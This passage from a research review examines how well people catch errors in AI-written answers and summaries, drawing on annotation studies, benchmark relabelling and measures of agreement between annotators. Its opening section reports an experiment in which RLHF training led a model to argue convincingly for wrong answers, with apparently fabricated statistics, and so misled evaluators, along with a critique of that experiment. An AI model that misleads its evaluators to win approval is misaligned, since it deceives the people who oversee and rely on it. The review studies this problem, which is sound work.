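| Passages, reward from the same task | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Passages, reward from Chatbot Arena | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% | 45.7% |

Evaluators who guessed at random would approve half of the wrong answers to the passage questions. The actual evaluators approved slightly less than half before RLHF and far more than half afterwards, though the model had hardly become more accurate. Carelessness is an unlikely cause, because evaluators used their full three minutes with both versions of the model. The evaluators' error rates rose for 71% of them in one passage experiment and 76% in the other, so the result was not due to a few gullible people.

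Comments from the evaluators suggest that, before RLHF, the model's arguments for wrong answers often had obvious flaws, such as defending one option at the start and the other at the end. After RLHF, the arguments were consistent, their fallacies were harder to see, and their evidence was more convincing. In one case, the trained model argued for a wrong answer about open-access publishing with quotations full of economic statistics, which Wen and colleagues describe as fabricated. The evaluator agreed with the answer and gave the statistics as a reason. Evaluators also became more likely to say they were 100% confident in a wrong answer.

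Wen and colleagues present these results as an unintended effect of standard training. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute that in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They read the experiment's code and found that the training had cut the passages down to a few hundred tokens. In 86% to 88% of cases, a newer language model judged that the shortened passage didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model received the question, the two options and the argument without the passage, so it could reward an argument for sounding good but had no way to check whether it was right. Under those conditions, a model can hardly learn anything except persuasion. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the original training, the model gave the same letter, A or B, for about 98% of its answers.

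Chandna and colleagues then repeated the Chatbot Arena version with the full passages, a newer model, and a prompt that had the model reason before it answered. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, compared with about 50% throughout the original experiment. To test the effect of the passages, they cut them again but kept the other changes. Accuracy again stayed near chance, but they no longer saw the reward rise while accuracy fell, as they had when they repeated the original training. The missing text therefore explains why the model didn't learn to answer correctly, but the pattern in the original experiment also seems to have depended on the older model or the prompt.

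Wen and colleagues told their critics that they had limited the information deliberately, because human raters also lack the time to read long sources. Chandna and colleagues reply that Wen and colleagues' paper does not mention this choice. Chandna and colleagues also found that the training for the programming problems had cut off about a third of the prompts, but they did not rerun that experiment in full.

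The critics accept that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead. They object that this experiment is poor evidence of how strongly ordinary RLHF does so, and they seem to be right. But they did not repeat the study with human evaluators, and their findings do not change its results. The 35 evaluators approved far more wrong answers when the arguments were more polished, whatever had caused the model to write them. That finding is more relevant to how well people detect errors. It applies to readers who have the source in front of them but too little time to use it, which probably describes many people who check long summaries.

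### What short sessions leave out

Participants in these experiments mostly had to judge by plausibility. Anderl and colleagues excluded 44 of the 600 people recruited for their first experiment for looking the information up online. This made the comparison between formats cleaner, but conscientious readers should look things up. After the experiment by Nahar and colleagues, 82% of participants named search engines among their main sources of general information. When asked why they had judged answers to be fabricated, 71% mentioned claims that could not be verified, 58% mentioned errors of logic, and 58% mentioned a lack of common sense. Readers who can look things up would probably catch more of the errors that depend on a checkable fact. These experiments can't show whether people would do so unprompted, because participants were asked to rate accuracy.

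The high share of wrong answers probably has the opposite effect. Two thirds of the answers in the experiment by Nahar and colleagues were fabricated, and half of the texts in the Polish experiment and in those by Anderl and colleagues were false or partly false. As with the distorted trivia questions, errors this common may have kept participants more alert than someone whose chatbot has been consistently right.

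A rating for a whole answer also doesn't show what the reader noticed. Someone who gives the answer about a pale violet Sun a 2 may have spotted the wrong colour, or may distrust answers that begin with "surprisingly". An editor correcting a text has to find the specific claim that is wrong, which is harder than feeling uneasy about a paragraph. It is harder still in a report of several thousand words, where general unease gives little idea of where to look. Even in the experiment by Wen and colleagues, which used long source passages, evaluators judged a short argument and had only one conclusion to accept or reject.

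Participants had not asked the questions themselves, either. A patient who hopes to stop taking blood pressure tablets has a motive to believe that most people don't need them, which a student in a psychology experiment usually lacks. Anderl and colleagues leave open how much a topic's relevance changes the effect of the format.

Single sessions also can't show how trust or attention changes with use. The Polish study found that frequent users were no more credulous, but it compared different people at one moment and had only 146 participants. Oliveira and colleagues followed the same evaluators over several months. The evaluators became more familiar with the criteria but not clearly more accurate. The researchers cut the number of questions from round to round, partly because the work was so tiring. The questions and scoring forms also changed over the same period, so the effect of practice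 can't be isolated.

The age of the models matters more for some of these results than for others. The format experiments used texts that researchers had written or edited themselves, so newer models do not make them obsolete. The detection rates from Nahar and colleagues are more dated because they depend on errors that GPT-3.5 produced when the researchers told it to make things up, and readers no longer need to catch mistakes like a neon green Sun. For the passage questions, Wen and colleagues used a small version of Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023. Its arguments pushed experienced readers below chance. A stronger model could presumably write better arguments, though it would also have fewer wrong answers to defend.

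## How many errors annotators miss in AI-written summaries

Annotators miss many errors in AI-written summaries, even though they have the source and know their job is to find errors. Researchers have mostly learned this by rechecking texts that had already been labeled, either more carefully or with different people, so the miss rates are only as reliable as the second check.

### Crowd workers, freelancers and researchers

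The most thorough comparison of annotators comes from STORYSUMM (Subbiah et al., 2024), a set of 96 story summaries. Three language models each summarised the same 32 amateur short stories from Reddit. The stories averaged 767 words and the summaries 139, so annotators had far less to read than in a research report. They had to say whether a summary misrepresented the story or added unsupported details, but could ignore the summary's comments on the story's themes.

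The researchers first gave the summaries to two groups of four people: crowd workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and freelancers from the hiring platform Upwork. A summary counted as faithful if at least three of the four people in a group said so. The Mechanical Turk workers called 97% of the summaries faithful and the freelancers 64%. The researchers also did the task themselves. The text of their paper gives their figure as 45%, but a later table gives 55%, which fits the 43 summaries that they flagged, so 45% may be the share they called unfaithful.

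The Mechanical Turk workers flagged about three summaries, so they caught at most 5% of the 60 that the researchers eventually judged unfaithful. Subbiah and colleagues advise against using the platform for this kind of work.

In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024) asked Mechanical Turk workers whether 400 short texts were consistent with a source. The texts were summaries, chatbot replies, claims to verify and paraphrases. Three workers judged each text and explained their answers. The researchers accepted 1,200 submissions and rejected 1,163, often because the explanations made no sense, contradicted the answer or copied the text. Even after this filtering, the workers judged 75.8% of the texts consistent by majority vote, about twice the true share. Of the texts that all three workers called consistent, 37.9% contained an error according to both the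 original labels and the researchers' corrected ones.

Workers who judged more texts were more accurate. They may have improved with practice, or conscientious workers may have been more likely to continue. Nahum and colleagues deliberately hired workers who met only minimal requirements, so their results do not apply to crowd workers whom researchers select and train.

Training does not remove the problem. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) describes annotators who labelled each sentence of AI answers written from supplied documents. After two rounds of training, an individual annotator was right about 77% of the time, and when two annotators agreed, they were right 89% of the time. The researchers suspect that the long source documents made the task harder. These accuracy figures reflect both missed errors and false alarms.

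### What three procedures caught

Subbiah and colleagues dropped the Mechanical Turk workers and compared the three procedures whose labels they later merged. In the first, three freelancers who had passed a test marked each sentence of a summary as faithful or unfaithful and explained each error. The researchers counted the summary as unfaithful if at least two freelancers marked the same sentence as unfaithful.

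In the second procedure, three of the researchers judged each summary as a whole and discussed disagreements until they agreed on a label, which took about ten hours in total. In the third, GPT-4 listed possible errors in each summary and was instructed never to answer that there were none. Three new freelancers responded to each suggestion and then judged the summary.

The merged labels called only 37.5% of the summaries faithful. The percentages they report imply the following counts.

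| Procedure | Summaries flagged | Unfaithful summaries caught, out of 60 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freelancers, sentence by sentence | 35 | 35 (58%) | 0 |
| Researchers, whole summary | 43 | 43 (72%) | 0 |
| Freelancers with AI-suggested errors | 65 | 50 (83%) | 15 |

Subbiah and colleagues write that the freelancers who worked without suggestions found "only 2/3 of the errors", but 35 out of 60 summaries is closer to three fifths. They may have counted individual errors instead.

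The zeros in the last column are true by definition, because the researchers accepted everything that they or the freelancers in the first procedure had flagged. Only the third procedure could produce false alarms, and it wrongly flagged 15 of the 36 faithful summaries. In one case, GPT-4 objected to a summary that called the narrator a victim of a curse, on the grounds that the curse was aimed at her father. The freelancers agreed with GPT-4, although the narrator says in the story that the curse had condemned her to her way of life.

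The voting rule probably explains some of the freelancers' misses, because an error counted only if at least two of the three flagged it. This protects against careless flags, but it also discards errors that only the most careful reader noticed.

Errors that all three procedures caught tended to concern the main events of a story, while those that only some caught were often small details or slight changes of meaning. One summary describes a woman who "is turned down by a gay man who calls her a Karen". In the story, one man turns her down and his husband calls her a Karen. Only the freelancers who saw GPT-4's suggestions caught this. The rejection and the insult belong to the same scene, so the sentence matches the reader's general memory of what happened, much as Moses fits a question about the Ark even though the right name is Noah.

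Another story begins with a narrator longing for his valentine and repeating "Her heart was mine". He then kills her and eats her heart. One summary says the story follows someone "who dreams of finding love on Valentine's Day", and the freelancers who checked it sentence by sentence missed this error. The story's opening seems to support the sentence, and only the ending shows that it is wrong.

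Errors also seem to have become harder to spot as the models improved. The freelancers flagged 15 summaries by the older models (Davinci-3, ChatGPT and Claude 2), and all three freelancers marked the same sentence in 9 of them. They flagged 20 summaries by the newer models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3) and were unanimous about only 5. This is weak evidence, because the numbers are small and the two groups of models summarised different stories. All six models are now obsolete, and the study can't show whether the trend has continued.

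### Errors that nobody found

The merged labels may be incomplete too. With the formula that Pólya applied to misprints, one can estimate the true number of unfaithful summaries from the overlap between two of the procedures. Ecologists call the method capture–recapture and use it to estimate the size of an animal population from the number of marked animals in a second catch. Subbiah and colleagues do not make this calculation, but they report the counts it needs.

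The freelancers who worked without suggestions flagged 35 summaries and the researchers flagged 43. Both groups flagged 24 of the same summaries, which gives an estimated total of 35 × 43 / 24, or about 63. Together they flagged 54, so they would have missed about nine. The freelancers with AI suggestions found six more, bringing the known total to 60 and leaving about three undiscovered.

The formula assumes that the two groups' finds were independent, so the true total is higher if both noticed the same obvious errors and missed the same subtle ones. The third procedure offers a partial check. Of the 50 unfaithful summaries it caught, the freelancers without suggestions had flagged 29 and the researchers 35, with 20 flagged by both. For these counts, the formula gives 29 × 35 / 20, or about 51, which is close to the 50 caught.

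This check covers only errors that GPT-4 suggested or that people recognised once they were looking for them, so 63 is better read as a minimum. The calculation also counts summaries rather than individual errors, so a summary with four errors counts as caught if someone notices one of them. Each group may therefore have missed a larger share of the individual errors.

### Labels that a second check overturned

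Peisakhovsky and colleagues built the FINAL benchmark, published in 2025, from DeFacto, a 2023 dataset in which people explained what was wrong with short summaries and corrected them. The researchers suspected that more human annotation would uncover few new errors, so they asked GPT-4o to list as many possible errors as it could and then judged each suggestion themselves.

DeFacto's annotators had labelled 500 of the selected summaries as consistent with their source. The second check found errors in 128 of them (26%) and confirmed 284 as consistent. The researchers dropped the remaining 88 because they could not settle whether GPT-4o's objections were valid. Without those 88, 31% of the summaries contained an error. In one unclear case, a summary said that the astronaut Chris Hadfield had left the International Space Station, while the source said only that it was time for him to leave.

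Many borderline cases are plausible inferences that the source never states. In *Analyzing LLM Behavior in Dialogue Summarization*, Ferracane, Lipton and Ramprasad (2024) found that such inferences made up about 38% of the errors in dialogue summaries by GPT-4 and Alpaca, a smaller language model, but only 1% of errors by an older, specially trained summariser. In one dialogue, Peyton asks Cameron to bring a video game, and Cameron answers "Honey, I am not having enough time to come home". The summary calls Peyton the couple's daughter, though nobody in the dialogue says so. Ferracane and colleagues consider some such inferences reasonable in casual conversation, but point out that inferring diabetes from a patient's remarks about blood sugar is more serious. Whether accepting an inference counts as missing an error therefore depends on the annotator's instructions.

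Known errors across all the summaries rose from 1,627 to 2,131, which suggests that the first annotators had found about three quarters of the errors now known. The comparison is rough because the researchers dropped 181 summaries, so the two totals do not cover exactly the same texts. DeFacto's annotators were also working to help correct summaries and did not need to list every error, but that does not explain any errors they missed in the 128 summaries they had labelled free of errors.

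False alarms were much rarer than missed errors in DeFacto. In a sample of 400 summaries, Peisakhovsky and colleagues removed 21 of the 655 recorded errors (3%) because they were not errors. For example, one summary said that almost half of school closures in Wales over the past decade were in rural areas. In the source, 89 of the 157 closures between the academic years 2006–07 and 2015–16 were rural. The annotator rightly objected to "almost half", since it was more than half, but wrongly objected to "the past decade". The method may explain part of the difference between missed errors and false alarms, because the researchers had GPT-4o search for missed errors as aggressively as possible but removed false alarms only when they noticed them while rewriting the explanations.

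More recent work has found even larger gaps in the error labels of RAGTruth, a widely used set of texts that AI systems wrote from supplied documents. *RT4CHART* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier re-annotation of 408 of these texts, called RAGTruth++. Two annotators independently reviewed each text, and the number of passages marked as errors rose from 86 to 865. Two of the RT4CHART researchers then re-annotated 2,675 RAGTruth texts and found 1.68 times as many cases of hallucination as the original labels showed.

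The second increase is much smaller than the first, perhaps partly because it counts texts with at least one marked passage, so marking more passages in the same text doesn't raise it. Both counts also depend on the definition of an error. Yu and colleagues count true but unsupported statements as errors, so some of the new labels may reflect a stricter standard instead of a closer reading.

### Missed errors and false alarms

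Nahum and colleagues also checked existing labels, but they looked equally for missed errors and false alarms, which the other studies did not. They sampled 160 texts from each of four datasets, including the BBC article summaries that Maynez and colleagues labelled in 2020. They combined the judgements of two language models, GPT-4 and PaLM 2, and compared the result with the existing label. When these differed, two of the researchers judged the text without seeing either answer.

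| Type of text | Models disagreed with the label | Researchers found the label wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 39.4% | 16.9% |
| Chatbot replies | 34.4% | 21.2% |
| Claims to verify | 17.5% | 8.1% |
| Paraphrases | 22.5% | 6.2% |

The right-hand column combines missed errors and false alarms. Nahum and colleagues' percentages imply about 84 wrong labels among the 640 texts. In 58% of the corrections, or about 49 texts, they changed the label from inconsistent to consistent, so the original annotators had flagged an error that was not there. The other 42%, or about 35 texts, contained errors the annotators had missed. The annotators had originally labelled around 235 texts as consistent and 405 as inconsistent, so roughly 15% of the texts labelled consistent contained an error, and roughly 12% of those labelled inconsistent did not.

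Nahum and colleagues do not give this breakdown for the summaries alone, but false alarms must have been common there. Annotators had labelled only about one in ten summaries in that dataset as consistent, or around 17 in a sample of 160. The researchers corrected 27 labels, and at most about 17 of those corrections could have been for missed errors, so about ten or more must have been for false alarms. In one false alarm among the chatbot replies, an annotator had rejected "She is the nominee in 2016", although the source identified Hillary Clinton as the Democratic nominee for president in 2016.

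The researchers also missed errors when working alone. They discussed the texts on which their labels differed, and 69% of the resulting changes were from consistent to inconsistent, typically because one of them had seen an error that the other had overlooked. They did not recheck texts on which both language models agreed with the original label, so any error that the annotators and the models had all missed stayed in the data. The percentages in the table are therefore probably too low.

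### One label for a whole summary

Most benchmarks for summaries give each summary a single label. *Averaging Bias* (Zhang, Feng and Zhou, 2026) examined whether annotators follow the strict rule and reject a summary if any sentence is unfaithful, or approve it when most of it is right. If one of a summary's three sentences is wrong, the summary scores 0 under the strict rule but 0.67 if the sentence scores are averaged.

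The four benchmarks had no human labels for individual sentences, so the researchers had five language models judge each sentence. They then scored every summary using both the average and the strict rule, and compared the scores with the human labels for the summaries. The average matched the human labels better than the strict rule did for all five models on two benchmarks, and for three of the five on the other two.

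Zhang and colleagues calculated that the models' error rates were too low to explain this pattern. Model errors could make the strict rule look like a bad match even if the annotators had followed it, because when a model wrongly flags one sentence, the strict score drops to 0 but the average barely changes. The researchers labelled 492 sentences by hand to check, and found that the models' error rates ranged from about 10% to 29%.

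For more direct evidence, they looked for summaries that people had labelled faithful but in which all five models flagged at least one sentence. These made up 2% to 40% of the summaries labelled faithful, depending on the benchmark. An annotator reviewed up to 25 of them from each benchmark and confirmed 61 of the 78 flagged sentences as errors. This suggests that in the benchmark with the 40% figure, roughly three in ten summaries labelled faithful contained an error.

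The samples were small, and confirmation rates ranged from 50% to 89%. Many of the errors in HaluEval, the benchmark with the highest rate, were leftover website text such as navigation menus, which a reader could easily ignore because it makes no claim about the story.

Labelling each sentence separately did not appear to uncover more errors in STORYSUMM. Freelancers who judged whole summaries called 64% of them faithful, and a different group who labelled each sentence called 63.5% faithful. The rules for counting votes also differed, so this is not a clean comparison. Zhang and colleagues also found unsupported details in some sentences that people had labelled faithful.

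### How wrong labels distort scores

Researchers use annotators' labels to score both the models that write summaries and the tools that check them. When annotators miss errors, the models look more accurate than they are. For example, Mechanical Turk workers labeled 97% of the 96 summaries in STORYSUMM as faithful, while the merged labels rated 37.5% as faithful.

When annotators miss errors, a better checking tool can score lower than a worse one. Suppose 50 of 100 summaries contain an error but annotators flagged only 30 of them. A tool that flags all 50 gets a precision of 60%, because the 20 that the annotators missed count as false alarms. A tool that flags only the same 30 gets a perfect score.

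In STORYSUMM, Subbiah and colleagues tested FABLES, a method in which language models split a summary into claims and check each one. Measured against the labels of the freelancers who worked sentence by sentence, FABLES had a balanced accuracy of 67.1% and the researchers' own labels 68.7%, so the tool could have seemed as good as an expert. Against the merged labels, FABLES scored 65.3% and the researchers 85.8%, though this comparison favours the researchers because the merged labels include everything they flagged. By the merged labels, only 51% of the summaries that FABLES passed were faithful.

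Wrong labels can also change which model appears to be best. Nahum and colleagues scored nine models on the original and the corrected labels using ROC AUC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen consistent text a higher score than a randomly chosen inconsistent one. With the corrected labels, GPT-4 rose from 0.81 to 0.93 and from third place to first. DeBERTa-v3, a smaller model that the researchers had trained on the original labels, fell from 0.84 to 0.80 and from second place to eighth. The researchers suggest that it had learned the annotators' habit of labelling too many texts as inconsistent.

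The method gave GPT-4 an advantage, though. The researchers corrected a label only if the combined judgement of GPT-4 and PaLM 2 had disagreed with it, so each correction brought the labels closer to that judgement. Some of the improvement may therefore come from how the researchers chose which texts to recheck.

A similar conflict affects the RAGTruth work, because Yu and colleagues both re-annotated the data and built a checking tool that they tested on it. On the 2,675 texts they relabelled, their tool had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.845, compared with 0.724 for the best competing tool. On RAGTruth++, which other researchers had labelled, the scores were 0.776 and 0.424. Their tool's lead was larger on the labels they had not made, so their own annotation is less likely to explain the advantage.

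Zhang and colleagues point out that researchers usually rank checking tools by how well they agree with human labels. When those labels reflect the average quality of a summary, a tool that overlooks one wrong sentence in an otherwise accurate summary can rank above a tool that flags it.

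## Disagreement between annotators and what agreement scores show

Annotators who check the same text often give it different labels, and researchers usually have to turn those labels into one. A disagreement may mean that somebody missed an error or that careful people read the text differently, and it lowers the agreement score in the same way in either case.

### Why annotators differ

Sometimes one annotator overlooks an error that another sees. *Ranking Generated Summaries by Correctness* (Falke, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2019) quotes a news article saying that New York police cadets could be taking courses against racial profiling if a federal judge approves new training materials. An AI-written summary says that the materials are approved. An annotator who reads quickly can easily miss that the summary left out the "if".

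Annotators can also overlook the passage that supports a correct statement. In *Real-World Summarization*, Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood (2025) had crowd workers compare short AI-written hotel advertisements with longer descriptions of the same hotels. The researchers suspect that workers who couldn't quickly find a fact in a long description marked it as an error.

Other disagreements come from ambiguous sentences. *Faithful, Unfaithful or Ambiguous?* (Koupaee, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a summary saying that Angela Merkel made a remark about Europe "after US President Donald Trump's comments on climate change and Brexit". The summary is unfaithful to its source if this means that Trump commented on both subjects, but faithful if it means that Merkel spoke after Trump's comments on climate change and after Brexit itself.

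Annotators also disagree about whether a detail is a reasonable inference or an invention. In *Is the Top Still Spinning?*, Subbiah, Kim and colleagues (2025) examined why people had disagreed about the story summaries in STORYSUMM. One summary describes an alien abduction, while the story mentions only strange figures. Many readers accept the aliens as a reasonable conclusion, but others object that the story never mentions them.

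Finally, annotators may notice the same problem but mark different words. In an example from the hotel study's instructions, an advertisement says that a hotel in Istanbul is a 15-minute drive from Schiphol Airport, which is in Amsterdam. The instructions mark the airport as incorrect and the driving time as impossible to check. An annotator who marks the whole sentence as one incorrect statement has noticed the error, but their labels only partly match those in the instructions.

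Subbiah and colleagues found that the most common source of ambiguity in the story summaries was vague or misleading wording, and the least common was stating outright something the author had deliberately left open. Annotators also disagreed about human-written summaries. Three freelancers all gave the same label to 73% of the sentences in the AI-written summaries and 76% of those in summaries by graduate students. That difference could easily be due to chance, though there were only 15 student summaries.

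### Scoring whole summaries or single clauses

*LONGEVAL* is the best-known experiment on reducing disagreement between annotators. Krishna and colleagues first surveyed 162 papers from 2018 to 2022 that tested summarisation systems on datasets with average summaries of at least 150 words. In 73% of the papers, nobody evaluated the long summaries by hand. Of the 44 papers that did include human evaluation, 37 had people judge each summary as a whole, and only 12 reported how well the annotators agreed.

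The researchers then compared two ways of scoring the same 120 summaries of science fiction stories and medical papers. Some were written by people and some by AI systems, and they averaged a little over 200 words. In the first method, three people gave each summary a single score, from 1 to 100 for the stories and from 0 to 5 for the medical papers. In the second, the researchers split the sentences into clauses, and three people decided whether the source supported each clause. The score was the percentage of supported clauses.

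The table shows how much annotators' scores differed, as an average standard deviation on a 100-point scale. For half of the AI-written medical summaries, the researchers stopped the systems from copying six or more words in a row from the paper.

| Summaries | Scored as a whole | Scored clause by clause |
|---|---|---|
| Stories | 18.5 | 6.8 |
| Medical papers | 11.8 | 7.3 |
| Medical papers, copying limited | 11.7 | 9.3 |

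Clause-by-clause scoring reduced the spread in every case, but least when the systems had to use their own words. Both methods ranked the summarisation systems in the same order.

Judging every clause takes a long time, so Krishna and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if each annotator had judged only a random half. They compared the resulting ranking of the summaries with the full one using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. Tau was between 0.78 and 0.89, and the paper's abstract gives the upper figure. Judging only half the clauses increased the spread between annotators by 30% to 40%. For the medical papers, judging 30% of the clauses or fewer gave a wider spread than scoring the summary as a whole.

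Judging a sample of clauses may be enough to rank summaries, but it is a poor way to find errors. An annotator who judges a random half of a summary's clauses has a 50% chance of missing its only wrong one. The researchers acknowledge that sampling may work badly for summaries with very few errors, but say that systems at the time made many. This limitation probably matters more for newer systems.

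They also tested whether it helps to point annotators to the relevant passages in the source. They changed 50 clauses in human-written story summaries by swapping names or inserting negations, and mixed them with 50 unchanged ones. Annotators judged 93% of the clauses correctly without highlighting and 92% with it, even when the researchers had chosen the highlighted passages by hand. Highlighting saved time at first, but the advantage faded as annotators got to know the story. For the first five clauses, the median time per clause fell from 116 seconds to 85 with automatic highlighting and 60 with hand-picked passages.

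Four of the five annotators who later answered questions about the highlighting said it was useful only sometimes. It helped most when the summary was largely correct and close to the wording of the source. When a clause was wrong, there was often no relevant passage to highlight, and annotators had to search the whole document to be confident that nothing supported the clause.

### How averaging narrows the spread

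One might conclude from the narrower spread that people judge clauses more accurately than whole summaries. But averaging many yes-or-no labels narrows the spread by itself. Krishna and colleagues report that all three annotators agreed on 82% of the story clauses, so they split two to one on the other 18%. If a supported clause is worth 100 points and an unsupported one 0, the three labels for a split clause have a standard deviation of about 57.7 points. Clauses on which everyone agreed have a standard deviation of zero. Averaging the variances, which are the squares of the standard deviations, gives the typical spread for a single clause:

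√(0.18 × 57.7²) ≈ 24.5 points

The spread for single clauses, 24.5 points, is larger than the 18.5 points for whole summaries. It shrinks only when the clause labels are averaged. If a summary has 20 clauses, which is plausible for its length, and disagreements on different clauses are independent, the standard deviation of the average is 24.5 / √20, or about 5.5 points. For the medical papers, where all three annotators agreed on 74% of clauses, the same calculation gives about 6.6 points. The measured spreads were a little wider, as one would expect if some annotators were consistently stricter than others.

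Annotators can also give similar scores while disagreeing about which clauses are wrong. If one annotator rejects clauses 1 and 2 of a 20-clause summary and another rejects clauses 3 and 4, both give it 90%, so the spread between their scores is zero even though they rejected none of the same clauses.

The comparison is also harder to interpret because different people did the two kinds of scoring, and they used different scales. On a scale from 0 to 5, the smallest possible disagreement is equal to 20 points out of 100. Nobody had a complete list of the errors in the 120 summaries, so the experiment can't show which method found more of them.

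Some indirect evidence suggests that labeling smaller units might expose errors that a sentence label hides. Zhang and colleagues found that people's labels for single sentences also resemble averages. In two datasets, those labels matched the average of language models' verdicts on the separate claims in a sentence better than they matched the strict rule. But in STORYSUMM, freelancers who went sentence by sentence approved about as many summaries as those who judged each summary as a whole. Clause labels do help editors by showing where the problem is.

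### How many annotators a label needs

Falke and colleagues tested how many crowd workers it takes to match more careful annotators. Two people from their laboratory labelled 140 sentences from 50 AI-written news summaries and merged their labels into one reference set. The researchers then collected 14 crowd labels for each sentence. They merged different numbers of these labels with a statistical model that accounts for each worker's reliability, and measured how well the result agreed with the reference set. Agreement was substantial with three workers and stopped rising at nine, where kappa was 0.74.

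*LLMs as Factual Reasoners* (Laban, Kryściński and colleagues, 2023) overstates this study's result by citing it as showing that some level of consensus takes ten or more annotators. The plateau is more informative than the exact number. Adding workers cancels out their random mistakes but not the mistakes most of them share. Some of the remaining gap may also be due to errors by the two laboratory annotators.

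Annotators' skill can matter more than their number. When Krishna and colleagues tested candidates on clauses with planted errors, crowd workers from Mechanical Turk were right 62% of the time, and freelancers with professional writing experience were right 90% of the time. Guessing would have given about 50%. If nine such crowd workers made independent mistakes, a majority vote would be right about 77% of the time, still well below the freelancers' 90%.

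Laban and colleagues reduced disagreement by making the task easier. In their protocol, SummEdits, an annotator first checks a summary against its source and discards it if it has any flaw. Otherwise, a language model produces many slightly edited versions, and the same annotator labels each one as consistent, inconsistent or borderline. In one example, based on a Shakespeare play, the original summary says that a character's alliance with the Volscians, Rome's enemies, will endanger Rome. An edited version says that his alliance with the Romans will endanger the Volscians. The annotator already knows the source and the correct summary, so they only have to judge the change.

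The researchers used this protocol to build a set of 6,348 summaries in ten fields, including legislation, podcasts and sales calls, for about $3,000. They estimate that the usual method would cost twenty times as much per field. At least a fifth of the summaries in each field had more than one annotator. The annotators' average kappa was 0.82 across the three labels, and 0.92 after the researchers removed every summary that any annotator had labelled borderline.

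That agreement is weak evidence of how well people check an ordinary AI-written summary, because they normally have no verified version to compare it with. The verified version seems to help, since GPT-4, then a new model, improved its balanced accuracy from 82% to 89% when the researchers provided it. They estimated people's balanced accuracy at 91%, so people still made mistakes on this easier task. The protocol also depends on the first check, because an error that the annotator misses in the original summary can carry over into all its edited versions.

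### Marking the exact words

Annotators agree less when they have to mark the words that are wrong. Schmidtová and colleagues recruited 124 crowd workers to check 496 hotel advertisements. Two workers read each advertisement and marked any text that was incorrect, misleading or impossible to check against the description. This produced two sets of annotations, A and B, each combining many workers' labels.

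The researchers ran the task separately for hotels with shorter and longer descriptions. They compared the two sets using F1, which is 1 if the annotators mark exactly the same errors and 0 if they have none in common. In the more lenient version, two marks match if they overlap, while the stricter version also requires them to give the same type of error.

| Hotel descriptions | Errors marked in set A | Errors marked in set B | F1, any overlap | F1, overlap and same type |
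|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter | 144 | 161 | 0.28 | 0.11 |
| Longer | 176 | 154 | 0.34 | 0.20 |

The two sets contained similar numbers of errors but mostly different ones, so anyone who saw only the totals would have concluded that the annotators broadly agreed. The overlap was slightly greater for longer descriptions, but false alarms were also more common there. Two workers who both fail to find a fact in a long description may both mark it as an error, which raises their agreement even though both are wrong.

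Much of this disagreement came from workers' mistakes. The researchers tested each worker with two advertisements containing obvious errors, such as a promise of Hudson River views from a hotel in Dubai. Only 24% of the workers passed both tests, even though the researchers paid a bonus for passing. Experts reviewed 60 of the marked errors and found that 32 were not errors. Schmidtová and colleagues conclude that crowd workers are unsuitable for tasks with long inputs and potentially subjective judgements. Their study doesn't show how much trained annotators' markings would overlap.

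### Combining labels

When several people label the same text, researchers need a rule for combining their labels. Suppose that three annotators work independently, and each catches 60% of the plain errors and 30% of the subtle ones but wrongly flags 5% of correct claims. The table shows the combined results under two common rules.

| Rule | Plain errors caught | Subtle errors caught | Correct claims flagged |
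|---|---|---|---|
| One annotator alone | 60% | 30% | 5% |
| At least two of three flag the claim | 65% | 22% | 0.7% |
| Any one of three flags the claim | 94% | 66% | 14% |

A majority vote nearly eliminates false alarms, but it catches fewer subtle errors than one annotator working alone. This happens whenever each annotator has less than a 50% chance of noticing an error, because anyone who notices it is usually outvoted. Accepting any annotator's flag catches far more errors but also produces many more false alarms. Real annotators tend to miss the same errors, so accepting any flag would help less than the table suggests.

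False alarms matter more when one flagged sentence is enough to reject a whole summary, as it was for Falke and colleagues. If annotators wrongly flag 5% of correct sentences, they will reject about 40% of flawless ten-sentence summaries, compared with about 7% if they wrongly flag 0.7%. A researcher estimating how many summaries contain errors may therefore prefer a majority vote, while an editor who has to find the errors has good reason to check every flag.

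Weighting annotators by reliability, as Falke and colleagues did, reduces the influence of careless workers. But if the weights depend on how often a worker agrees with the others, a careful worker who notices what the others miss could also get less weight.

Discussion avoids some of these problems, because an annotator who has found an error can show the others the passage that proves it. In STORYSUMM, the researchers who discussed their labels caught more unfaithful summaries than the freelancers whose labels needed a second vote, though the researchers may simply have been better checkers. But discussion is slow, and someone who argues well for a wrong label can mislead the others, much as GPT-4's suggestions misled some of the freelancers.

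### Disagreement as information or as noise

Combining labels makes most sense if a text has one right label and annotators disagree because some of them got it wrong. Laban and colleagues hold that a label should not depend on who the annotator was, and they use high agreement as evidence that their labels are valid. This approach works well for questions such as whether a hotel in Dubai overlooks the Hudson.

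Others treat disagreement as information. Schmidtová and colleagues had 19 to 22 usable judgements of each advertisement in a second set of 120 hotel advertisements. They kept the percentage of people who saw an invented detail instead of settling on a single label, then tested automatic checkers by how closely their scores followed that percentage. To do well on this test, a checker has to give intermediate scores to the texts that divide people.

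Subbiah and colleagues argue that some claims have no single right label because annotators on both sides have legitimate reasons. To test whether ambiguity causes disagreement, they had Claude 3.5 Sonnet rewrite unclear sentences in the story summaries to match the stories more closely. All three freelancers agreed on 36% of the original sentences and 57% of the rewritten ones. But the share of sentences that at least two freelancers called faithful also rose, from 20% to 89%. The rewriting evidently corrected errors as well as ambiguities, so clearer wording may explain only part of the rise in agreement.

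Koupaee and colleagues want researchers to identify ambiguous summaries first and score checkers only on the rest. Otherwise, they argue, a checker loses points for choosing a different but equally reasonable reading. But leaving out those summaries raises agreement without making anyone better at finding errors. Real reports also contain ambiguous sentences, and some readers will take the false meaning.

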